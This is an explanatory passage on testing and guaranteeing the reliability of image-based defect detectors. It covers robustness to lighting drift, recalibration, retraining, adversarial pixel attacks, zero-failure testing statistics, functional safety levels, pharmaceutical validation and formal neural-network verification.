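The last two rows of the table show Efe and Temizel's own remedy, a classifier that learns from artificial defects. A person describes the correct product in words. A language model proposes up to 20 ways to violate that description, an image editor applies them to pictures of defect-free products, and a person checks the results. The classifier then learns to tell the edited pictures from the originals. Each edited picture has the same lighting and camera position as its original, so the classifier cannot use brightness to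 tell which one is faulty.

Darkening and shrinking the pictures lowered the classifier's AUROC only from 93.2% to 92.5%, even in a version that had not been trained on such changes. A version that had been trained on them fell from 94.9% to 94.1%, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the training included the same kinds of change as the test. Efe and Temizel suspect, but did not separately test, that the classifier holds up because it compares evidence for "sound" with evidence for "faulty", and a darker image affects both. A detector like PatchCore measures only the distance from sound images.

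On unaltered images, however, the better version of the classifier trails SALAD and CSAD by 1.5 to 2.8 points, so one of those may suit a line with steady lighting better. The team also did not separately check how well the classifier catches real faults of a kind nobody had thought to generate.

Training on artificial defects does not by itself make a detector robust. GLASS also trains on artificial defects, and it lost 17 points on the engine blades. Zhang and colleagues found that some detectors trained this way missed small real defects on the blades, because many of the artificial ones were in the background and too easy to spot. Efe and Temizel's editor follows instructions about the product, which may avoid this problem, but they tested it on only five products and two kinds of simulated change.

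### Why simulated changes can mislead

Darkening a digital picture multiplies every pixel by the same factor and leaves the shadows where they were, whereas a failing lamp also makes the light uneven and the picture grainier. Shrinking a picture also imitates camera movement poorly, because moving a camera may reveal a different side of the part. The 2025 RobustAD paper, which introduces a benchmark with photographs taken under real changes of conditions, cautions that robustness to simulated changes may not carry over to real ones, as Efe and Temizel acknowledge. It also warns that a team that trains on a benchmark's own simulated changes has in effect seen the test in advance.

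Baitieva and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same eight detectors. For the simulated kind, they added noise, blur, shadows, colour changes and tilts to images from three datasets. PatchCore fell from 91.6% to 74.4%. RD4AD, which compares the outputs of two networks, had the largest drop of the eight, from 90.7% to 48.6%, which is no better than guessing. Under the real changes on the engine blades, however, RD4AD lost only 3.7 points, less than five of the other seven detectors did. These results show that an engineer could reject a suitable detector because of an unrealistic simulation. But the two tests used different products and changes of different severity, so they don't show how well a carefully matched simulation can predict reality.

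A factory can avoid much of this uncertainty by making the changes physically. An engineer can dim the lamp, move the camera slightly, and photograph a tray of known parts again. This takes longer than editing image files and covers only the changes someone thinks of, but it captures real shadows and reflections.

### Recalibrating on a few sound parts

A detector that still ranks parts correctly after a change may only need new examples of sound parts. *Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this is true on RobustAD, which covers metal parts, circuit boards and piled bags, each photographed under one original and five or six changed conditions. Its detectors work by nearest-neighbour distance, like PatchCore, and were built on four different networks. In the conditions where a detector lost at least 5 points of AUROC, the average loss was 20 to 45 points, depending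 on the network. Real changes can therefore do far more damage than they did to PatchCore on the engine blades.

Cao and colleagues then left each network alone and replaced only the stored examples, using 16 sound images from the new conditions. They measured the share of the loss that this recovered:

φ = (A_new reference − A_changed) / (A_original − A_changed)

Each A is an AUROC. If a detector falls from 95% to 65% and new examples bring it back to 92%, φ is 27/30, or 0.9. The median φ was between 0.93 and 0.99 for the four networks. The new examples recovered at least half the loss in 39 of the 40 combinations of network and condition. The team also gave the original reference 16 extra images, so having more examples cannot explain the gain. In most of these cases, the features still distinguished defective parts from sound ones, but the detector was comparing those features with an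 outdated reference.

Just four new images of sound parts raised PatchCore's AUROC on RobustAD from 70.8% to 84.8%. On the engine blades, four images raised it only from 71.1% to 73.1%. An outdated reference was the main reason for the low starting score on RobustAD, but not on the blades, where changed conditions had lowered PatchCore's performance only slightly. New images of sound parts cannot help much if the detector inspected the product poorly even before conditions changed.

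With so few images, a detector can mistake the quirks of individual parts for an effect of the new lamp. Cao and colleagues' own method, Renormaly, measures how far the new images of sound parts lie from the old ones on average, estimates how much of that distance could be chance, and corrects only for the rest. It can also make a partial correction before any new images arrive, because a lighting change affects nearly every patch of an image while a small defect affects only a few. Its AUROC on RobustAD was 85.4% with no new images and 91.3% with four.

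Han and colleagues' method, SPARC, uses up to eight images of defect-free parts. At each location in the picture, it finds how these images differ from one another and ignores those differences when inspecting later parts. This raised PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD 2 from 68.7% to 83.6%. On two datasets without deliberate changes in conditions, the effects were small and mixed, and some detectors got slightly worse. The method cannot distinguish differences caused by lighting from variation in the parts themselves, and it could hide a defect that resembles either.

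All of this assumes that the new images show sound parts. If 1% of parts are defective and an operator picks 16 at random, the chance of including at least one defective part is about 15%, so a person has to inspect the parts closely first. With PatchCore, a single image of a scratched part can add a patch of scratched metal to the store of normal examples, and the system will then treat similar scratches as normal.

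### Slow drift and retraining

Images can change suddenly, as when a lamp breaks, or gradually, as when a lens gathers dust or a tool wears down. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, Weatherly and Lin (2026) simulated gradual change on images of magnetic tiles. They distorted the images in ten increasingly severe steps, with separate experiments for colour, sharpness and geometry. They trained the detectors on each step in turn, then tested them on all ten.

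A model that adapts to new conditions can get worse at handling the old ones, which researchers call forgetting. This matters if the old conditions come back, as summer light does. Three published methods designed to prevent forgetting did poorly here, with AUROCs between 52% and 58% for changes in colour and sharpness. PatchCore reached about 83% with a simple precaution called replay, which mixes some saved old images with the new ones. Weatherly and Lin's method, which keeps a separate store for each step, reached 93% for colour and 89% for sharpness. When the geometry changed, every method was close to guessing, so tightening a loose camera mount would probably work better than retraining the model.

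Even when models scored well, they missed many defects. Weatherly and Lin set the threshold so that about 2.5% of the defect-free training images would exceed it. At that setting, PatchCore's sensitivity under colour drift was only 53%, despite its AUROC of 83.6%.

Retraining can help, as it did for ZF's clutch-spring inspection, but it needs correct labels. Labelling by hand is slow, but letting the model label its own new images would reinforce its mistakes. On the invented line under changed lighting, more than nine in ten rejected parts are sound. A classifier retrained on its own labels would learn to treat sound parts in poor light as defective. It would also learn to accept the kinds of defects it had missed, and no alarm would show that it was getting worse.

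*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) reduces this danger with two filters. The first discards images on which the model has low confidence. A model can also be wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar images, so the second discards images that differ too much from the original training data. In tests on inspection systems for printed popsicle sticks and glass bottles, fewer than 9% of the wrongly labelled images got through, and retraining on the remaining images improved performance on production images by up to 14% without harming it on the original ones. But the second filter also removes the most heavily changed images, which the model handles worst, so a large change still requires a person to label new examples.

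Retraining on recent parts carries a further risk when the product is getting worse. If a worn tool makes parts slightly rougher each day, and the factory keeps refreshing its training examples with parts that recently passed, the detector may come to accept a surface it would have rejected earlier, so someone has to compare current parts with a fixed standard.

### Checking the station with reference parts

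Reference parts can provide that standard. An operator keeps a few parts known to be sound and a few known to be defective, and runs them through the station at the start of each shift. Counting how many defective parts the system catches is a weak check, because a system whose sensitivity has dropped from 95% to 80% will still catch all of ten randomly chosen defective parts about one time in nine.

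Comparing scores gives an earlier warning. Because the same part goes under the camera each time, a steady rise in its score must come from the lamp, the camera, the part's position in its holder, or dirt and wear on the part itself. The best defective samples are those that score just above the threshold, because the system will miss them first. It may still detect a deep gouge long after it has begun to miss hairline cracks.

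Reference parts reveal changes in the station, but not in the material. If a supplier switches to a glossier coating, the old samples will score as they always did, so the factory also has to monitor the scores of ordinary production. Baitieva and colleagues note that most anomaly detectors could serve as drift alarms because they react strongly to unfamiliar images. The typical patch distance in an image is probably a better signal of drift than the largest one, because a new lamp or coating affects nearly all the patches, while a scratch affects only a few. Such an alarm shows only that something has changed. A person still has to find out what changed and whether the detector now misses more defects.

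### Natural shift and deliberate attack

Dust, worn tools and new suppliers change images by accident, whereas an attacker chooses the change that does the most harm. In a common form of attack, a program calculates how each pixel affects the anomaly score, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attacker, and repeats this many times while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The altered image can look the same to a person but cause the model to pass a part it would otherwise reject.

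*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) tests such attacks on three industrial datasets, including MVTec AD. It proposes a detector built on a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise from images. This detector withstood the attacks better than existing detectors, even those with added defences. The paper also extends the method to provide guarantees against small pixel changes.

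A guarantee that covers changes of up to two grey levels per pixel does not cover a dim lamp, because darkening an image by 20% changes a mid-grey pixel by about 26 levels. A detector that works well in poor light may still fail under an attack that changes no pixel by more than two levels.

Which threat matters more depends on who can reach the images and the parts. An attacker can alter pixels directly only by getting into the connection between the camera and the model. A supplier whose payment depends on passing inspection might instead try to mark or coat the parts, which is harder to do precisely. In a plant with trusted staff and a closed network, changes in lamps and materials will probably cause most of the errors. The factory can photograph parts under the conditions it expects and count these errors. The count is weak evidence that the model would withstand an attacker, who can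 look for a change that nobody tested.

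## How much testing does it take to show that a model is reliable enough?

A test in which a system makes no mistakes can still be weak evidence of reliability, because a bad system has a fair chance of passing a short test. An engineer can calculate how long the test needs to be before taking any photographs.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system misses a share p of all defective parts, and each part is an independent trial. The chance that it catches n defective parts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The engineer chooses n so that this chance is at most 5%:

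(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. If the system passes, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below p. This means that a system with a miss rate of p or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of having a miss rate below p.

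To show that its miss rate is below 0.1%, a system has to catch 2,995 defective parts without a miss. If 1% of parts are defective, finding that many takes about 300,000 parts from normal production, which is 30 working days of output from the hypothetical line. Someone also has to identify the defective parts by a more reliable method than the system under test. If that method overlooks 2% of defects, the system could miss the same defects without the test counting them, and its true miss rate could be 20 times the 0.1% limit.

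A zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. A system with a miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a miss rate of 0.01% would pass about 75% of the time. The engineer can permit one miss if the test uses about 4,740 defective parts, and the system with a 0.01% miss rate would then pass 92% of the time.

False alarms are much easier to measure, because sound parts are plentiful. One day's output from the invented line contains 9,900 of them, enough to estimate a 2% false-alarm rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

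### Detection curves and the 29-of-29 rule

A single miss rate lumps deep gouges together with hairline cracks. Engineers in non-destructive testing, who look for flaws with X-rays, ultrasound or the naked eye without damaging the part, instead plot the probability of detection against the size of the flaw. They show the inspector or machine a set of specimens with flaws of known size, record each one as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve such as

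ln( PoD / (1 − PoD) ) = β₀ + β₁ ln a

where PoD is the probability of detection, a is the flaw size, and β₀ and β₁ are the numbers that best fit the results. The size at which the curve reaches 90% is called a90. Because the curve comes from a limited number of specimens, engineers also draw a lower 95% confidence limit beneath it. The size at which that limit reaches 90% is a90/95, a more cautious figure and always the larger of the two.

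*Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) applies this method to people who look for flaws in images of welds. Detection varied for flaws between 15 and 40 microns, largely because the welds vary in thickness, so a flaw's size only partly explains how hard it is to see.

An older shortcut uses 29 specimens with flaws of about the same size. An inspector who detects 90% of such flaws would find all 29 with a probability of 0.9^29, or 4.7%, so 29 detections out of 29 support a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 specimens the probability is 5.2%, just above the 5% limit. The rule is easy to apply, but an inspector who passes could still miss one flaw in ten.

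### A detection curve for a deep learning inspector

In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) fitted such a curve to a deep learning crack detector. They tested it on 239 photographs from routine inspections in which an inspector had marked the crack's length on the steel. They set the threshold low, at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a person can discard a false alarm but cannot recover a missed crack. The model missed 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of the images.

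The table gives detection rates calculated from the fitted curves. The human curves come from an experiment by Campbell and colleagues and from a recommendation, based partly on expert opinion, by the engineering standards body DNV GL.

| Crack length | Model | Human inspectors (Campbell) | Human inspectors (DNV GL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 30 mm | 74% | 52% | 45% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
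| 300 mm | 95% | 99.5% | 88% |

The model's curve reaches 90% at about 117 mm. It stays above both human curves up to about 150 mm; beyond that, Campbell's curve is higher. But Campbell's experiment included no cracks longer than about 137 mm, so the 99.5% figure is an extrapolation.

The comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. Inspectors had already found all 239 cracks, so the test contains none that people overlooked, and the model may have used the marks that inspectors left beside the cracks. A human inspector who reported every dark line would also find more cracks, but would raise more false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) explains that engineers can compare two methods only at equal false-alarm rates, and Kompanets and colleagues did not match the rates.

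Kompanets and colleagues criticise sorting flaws into size groups, as the 29-of-29 rule requires. The choice of groups is arbitrary and can change the result, and each specimen provides information only about its own group. A fitted detection curve uses every specimen, but an engineer has to assume its shape. They also found that detection improved with image resolution. A detection curve therefore applies only to the camera and distance used to measure it, and a factory that changes its lens has to measure the curve again.

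### Failure rates for protective functions

When a machine could injure someone, engineers set a limit on dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave a protective function unable to protect people. Functional safety standards cover these functions, such as the control circuit that stops a press when someone opens its guard door. They do not apply to a camera that only sorts good springs from bad ones.

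The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. Level a allows between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in 10,000, according to IDEC, a maker of safety switches. Level e allows fewer than one in 10 million hours, according to Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. The wider IEC 61508 family of standards uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. The table compares the two scales for functions in frequent or continuous use and applies the zero-failure rule to each limit.

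| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Matching SIL | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | none | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 300,000 | 34 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 million | 114 |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 3 million | 340 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 3 | 30 million | 3,400 |

Engineers choose a level by considering how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, works through the example of a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. The knife can sever a hand and drops too fast to avoid, and the operator reaches under it in every cycle, so the main protective functions need level e. Under the standard, engineers may drop one level if accidents on comparable machines are rare, as they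 are with guillotines. But existing guillotines already have level e protection, so their good record does not justify a lower level.

Engineers can certify a guillotine without running it for 3,400 years. They add up the failure rates of the components in the chain, such as the door switch, the control logic and the drives. Manufacturers can estimate these rates from large numbers of identical parts.

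That method does not work for a model that must recognise people, because the model can miss someone even when every component is working. Suppose people step into a robot's working area four times an hour and a camera system misses one entry in 1,000. The system would fail dangerously once every 250 hours, 40 times as often as even level a allows. To meet level d, it would have to miss fewer than one entry in 4 million, and a zero-failure test would need 12 million entries.

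ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers both AI used inside protective functions and conventional protective functions that guard AI-run equipment. If a light curtain stops a robot whenever someone enters, the failure-rate limit applies to the curtain, so the factory does not have to prove that the model meets it. A follow-up with worked examples was still in draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

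### The driving calculation, ten years on

The best-known use of the zero-failure rule concerns self-driving cars. US drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles.

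A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, if the difference is real. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation. At the 2013 death rate, there would be about three deaths over that distance. If a fleet had one death, it would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

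The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common and the difference is large. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, about 3 instead of an expected 58. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' research institute IIHS, puts injury crashes per mile 81% below the human rate, based on about 50 million driverless miles. Both results concern the whole vehicle, including its other sensors and driving software, so they do not give a miss rate for the image-reading models.

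### Where the calculation breaks down

The zero-failure rule applies to independent trials, and a test often has fewer of these than images. Suppose an engineer photographs 100 defective parts 30 times each and the model catches the defect in all 3,000 pictures. If the model always gives the same result for every picture of a given part, the test contains only 100 independent trials and supports a miss rate below 3%, rather than below 0.1%. Video inflates the image count even faster because successive frames are nearly identical.

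The rule also assumes that the test defects resemble those on the line in type, size and imaging conditions. An engineer who fills the test with deep gouges learns little about hairline cracks. Even a representative test establishes only average reliability. A type of flaw that accounts for one in 3,000 defects has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,995. If that flaw could cause a recall, the engineer has to test the model on it separately, using specimens that contain it.

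After any change to a model, its old test results no longer directly cover it. ZF kept its error rate down by updating its models. If the invented line did the same every month, each model would be out of date before its test was finished, because the line needs 30 working days to produce enough defective parts to test for a 0.1% miss rate. Waymo pools miles from many software and hardware versions because dividing them up would leave too little data on each. Its record is therefore good evidence about the programme as a whole but weaker evidence about the latest version.

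If a factory reuses the 2,995 specimens for every new version, passing the test becomes weaker evidence of reliability, because developers can keep trying until a version passes. If they submitted 20 inadequate versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. In practice, versions tend to make similar mistakes, which lowers that figure, but developers can also study the failures and tune the next version to those specimens.

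### What engineers do instead

Simulation is the fastest way to get more trials. Engineers can create thousands of rare defects or near-collisions and repeat them for every new version of a model. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but they do not cover crashes that only a self-driving car would cause. Running more simulations also cannot correct errors in how the simulator represents the world.

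In a staged release, the system first runs without affecting production, then handles a small share of it, then more. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as results come in. A factory can also re-inspect a sample of the parts the system has passed. If 2,995 passed parts contain no defects, the factory can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the parts it ships are defective. This takes about a hundredth of the 300,000 parts needed to prove a miss rate of 0.1%, but the claim is much weaker, because on a line where 1% of parts are defective, the system could still miss about one defect in ten. Staged release limits the damage from early mistakes, but does not show that rare ones won't occur later at full scale.

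Comparing a new system with the inspector it replaces requires fewer specimens, because only the parts on which they disagree matter. Suppose they disagree on five defective parts and the new system is right about all five. If the two were equally good, this would happen one time in 32. The result is decent evidence that the new system misses fewer defects, but it does not give a miss rate, and the comparison does not reveal defects that both overlook. ZF's approved test could not rank its two systems on misses, because both caught all 88 defective springs.

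Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones, because there are no reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. Its results therefore show an improvement over current drivers as a group, but not necessarily over careful ones.

Engineers also use what they knew before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a safety engineers' mailing list, criticises Kalra and Paddock for ignoring the precautions that developers take before a car reaches the road. It considers instead how much each mile adds to the confidence they already had. Suppose earlier evidence makes an engineer 90% sure that a system's miss rate is 0.01%, with a 10% chance that it is 0.1%. After 1,000 defective parts without a miss, the chance of the higher rate falls to about 4%. If the engineer had started out only 50% sure of the lower rate, that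 chance would still be 29%. The method saves a lot of testing when the earlier evidence is good, but an engineer who starts out overconfident will still be overconfident after the test.

Waymo collects this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, with test results supporting each claim. The zero-failure rule is still useful for checking whether a developer's test record could support its claimed failure rate under ideal conditions. If it could not, the safety case needs other evidence for that rate.

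### Validating inspection of medicines and food

Drug makers must validate an inspection system, meaning show that it works, before they rely on it. Suppose a company wants to show that a camera catches at least 95% of each of six kinds of flaw in vials, such as cracks, glass particles and bad seals. The zero-failure rule requires 59 specimens per flaw. But with six separate tests, the system has six chances to pass one by luck. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the company needs 94 specimens of each flaw, or 564 in all.

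A camera that truly caught 99% of each type of flaw would catch the flaws in all 564 specimens only about one time in 290. So the company has to use more specimens and decide in advance how many misses to permit. If it raises that number after seeing the results, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

Companies in the EU may soon have specific guidance on this. Annex 22, a proposed addition on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines, would allow models that do not change in use and always give the same output for the same input. It would keep adaptive and generative models out of critical uses, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. A blog by the software company Scilife lists vision inspection among the systems the draft covers.

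The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. GMP Publishing reports that many respondents objected to banning specific technologies and preferred rules based on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 and began to reconsider the exclusion. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, reports that no final version had appeared by August 2026, and its guide to the annex still described it as a draft on 19 October. Drug makers can use the draft to prepare, but it is not yet binding.

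In an example from Scilife, a validated camera system has inspected vials reliably for a year when a routine update from the supplier replaces its detection model. The screen may look the same to the operator, but the factory is now running a model it never validated. Existing rules on computerised systems require the company to treat this as a change and assess its effects. The company can only do so if it knows about the change, so the purchase contract should require the supplier to announce every new model.

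Food makers have a similar problem at critical control points, the steps in a process that keep a hazard such as broken glass out of the food. Food safety manager Santoshi Muriki argues that an AI system doing this job needs the same validation as any other critical control. Muriki writes in *Trust, but verify* that factories are installing AI inspection faster than validation protocols are developing.

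Contaminated products are usually too rare to collect from the line, so testers have to make them. To show that a camera misses fewer than 1% of glass fragments above a certain size, a factory would need to plant fragments in 299 jars, and the camera would have to detect every one. Using the same fragment 299 times would mostly test whether the camera can detect that fragment, so testers should vary the size, shape, colour and position, and include hard cases such as clear glass at the bottom of a jar. The result would still apply only to the kinds of fragments they tested. If a new jar supplier used a different kind of glass, the factory would need to test again.

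## What can be mathematically guaranteed about an image model?

The aviation software standard DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification, because testing alone cannot show that software has no errors, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out.

Engineers have three main ways to supplement tests of an image model with a mathematical guarantee. Formal verification proves that the model gives the same answer for every image in a region around a given photograph. Randomized smoothing supports a similar claim, with high statistical confidence, for a model that gives the most common answer across many noisy copies of a photograph. Conformal calibration limits the share of defects that a system misses, but guarantees nothing about any single photograph.

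### Interval bounds on a two-pixel image

Imagine a camera with only two pixels, whose brightness values x1 and x2 run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A toy network computes

h = max(0, x1 − x2)

score = 1 − 2h

and passes the part if the score is positive. The max(0, ·) step, called a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Large image networks contain thousands or millions of these. For the image (0.5, 0.4), h is 0.1 and the score is 0.8, so the part passes.

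Suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.05, or about 13 grey levels out of 255. Interval bounds track the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one step at a time. Here x1 lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and x2 between 0.35 and 0.45, so x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 0.2. The same limits apply to h, so the score lies between 0.6 and 1. This simple arithmetic proves that the part passes on all of the infinitely many images in the region.

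If each pixel may change by up to 0.3, h can reach 0.7 and the lower bound on the score drops to −0.4, which no longer proves that the score is positive. The score can in fact be negative, because the image (0.8, 0.1) lies in the region and scores −0.4. The proof works for any limit on the pixel changes below 0.2.

In larger networks, interval bounds often fail to prove that an answer is stable even when it is. If a second neuron, g, computes the same value as h and the score is 1 − 2h + 2g, the two neurons cancel out and the score is always 1. Interval bounds treat the neurons as independent, so they include the impossible case where h is 0.7 and g is 0, which again gives a lower bound of −0.4. The bounds get looser with each layer, and in a deep network they soon become too wide to prove anything.

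### Splitting the region into cases

Branch-and-bound programs avoid this by dividing the region into cases and bounding each one separately. In the example, if x1 is no larger than x2, both neurons output 0 and the score is 1. If x1 is larger, both output x1 − x2, and the score is 1 − 2(x1 − x2) + 2(x1 − x2), which the program can simplify to 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so the proof is complete. When the bound for a case is still negative, the program looks for a counterexample or splits the case again.

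Each ReLU that might be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 30 undecided neurons allow more than a billion combinations. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the computation required by Reluplex, an early verifier, grows exponentially with network size, which limits it in practice to small regions. Newer programs track how each neuron depends on the pixels, which gives tighter bounds, and they never split a case whose bound is already positive. They also skip neurons that stay on, or stay off, throughout the region. A small region leaves fewer neurons undecided, so most proofs concern changes of only a few grey levels.

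### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers measure progress in the field through an annual contest, VNN-COMP. Organisers give each verifier a network, a region and a time limit, and the verifier must return a proof or a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, is a branch-and-bound program that runs on graphics processors, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

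Many of these cases involve aircraft controllers or short sentences, not pictures. The table shows the winner's results on some of the image tasks.

| Image task | Cases | Proved stable | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
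| Object detection (simplified YOLO) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

These shares don't measure how stable a typical network is, because the people who set the tasks removed many images that were easy to prove. But they show that a network's size is not the only obstacle. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and the winner settled all 18 of its cases, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. For these networks, 77 cases remained open even though no pixel could change by more than one grey level.

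The traffic-sign networks are built to run on cheap hardware, and the best of them classifies 96% of German signs correctly. No verifier proved any of the 45 cases, which allow changes of 1 to 15 grey levels, and the winning verifier found counterexamples for 36 of them.

A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it is faulty. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed program gave 94. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, far more than any rival, but the task contains almost no cases with a known counterexample, so it would rarely expose a faulty verifier. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds every number, so an image very close to the decision boundary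 can get a different answer on a different machine.

A factory that relies on a proof should therefore repeat it with a second verifier. The contest's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) instead verifies the certifying program itself.

### What provable stability costs in accuracy

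Engineers can make a network easier to verify by penalising it during training for bad worst-case bounds. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way. One network correctly classified 83.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A verifier could prove that 66.0% of the images would still be classified correctly after any change of up to two grey levels per pixel. The same design, trained to withstand changes of up to eight grey levels, had an accuracy of 57.2% and a proved share of 35.5%. Networks trained without this penalty exceed 95% accuracy on these photographs.

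Computing time also limits what can be proved. With up to 1,000 seconds for each image, the verifier could not settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases. A wider version of the two-grey-level network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its proved share was lower, at 60.3%, partly because the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images. An engineer who wants a guarantee may therefore have to choose a slightly less accurate model that is easier to analyse.

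### An Airbus classifier under changing light

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified a prototype neural network from Airbus. It classifies greyscale images taken from a taxiing aircraft as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and correctly classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%). The team then tried to prove that each of those 1,145 classifications would stay the same under a given change to the image.

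| Permitted change | Images proved stable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast up or down by 10% | 1,103 of 1,145 | 96% |
| Contrast up or down by 50% | 839 of 1,145 | 73% |
| Same shift in every pixel, up to 26 grey levels | 1,073 of 1,097 | 98% |
| Same shift in every pixel, up to 128 grey levels | 958 of 1,097 | 87% |
| Each pixel separately, up to 13 grey levels | 235 of 1,097 | 21% |
| Each pixel separately, up to 26 grey levels | 14 of 1,097 | 1% |

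The shares are calculated from 1,097 images and exclude another 48 whose analysis did not finish within 80 hours. For separate changes of up to 13 grey levels, the verifier found counterexamples for 325 images and could not reach a result for 537, so the 21% is a minimum.

The network withstands a large change in brightness far better than a small change that can differ from pixel to pixel. A brightness shift involves one unknown number, whereas changing each pixel of a 32 × 32 picture separately involves 1,024. To check brightness with a standard verifier, the team put an extra layer before the network, which takes one number, b, and adds it to every pixel. The verifier then looks for a value of b that changes the network's answer.

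The contrast layer works in a similar way. It multiplies each pixel's distance from an average grey μ by a factor c:

new pixel = μ + c × (old pixel − μ)

With μ set to 0, this becomes c × old pixel, which describes a lamp dimming evenly. An engineer on the invented line could use the same layer, with c between 0.8 and 1, to try to prove that a reject stays a reject as the lamp loses up to a fifth of its output. The proof would not cover a lamp that dims more on one side than on the other.

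Even for this small network, the team allowed more than six hours for a single query. They skipped about 60% of the queries because an answer that holds under a shift of 0.3 also holds under one of 0.2. They also used pictures shrunk from 224 × 224 pixels to 32 × 32, a size at which a vehicle may still be recognizable but a hairline crack would disappear. Airbus does not intend to use this network in its products.

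### Proofs about blur and camera movement

A change without a simple formula needs a more elaborate layer. *veriFIRE* (2026) is a case study of an industrial wildfire detector whose sensor blurs small bright targets. The manufacturer supplied a formula for the blur, but it was too complicated for the verifier. The team therefore trained a small network to approximate it from four inputs: the target's horizontal offset, vertical offset and intensity, and the spread of the blur. They placed this network in front of the detector and verified the two together. Any proof therefore applies to the approximated blur, but the team argues that the approximation error is negligible compared with the sensor's ordinary noise.

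Camera movement is harder still, because each pixel's value can jump from black to white and back as an edge passes over it. One VNN-COMP task covers it, and the winner proved 93 of its 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree.

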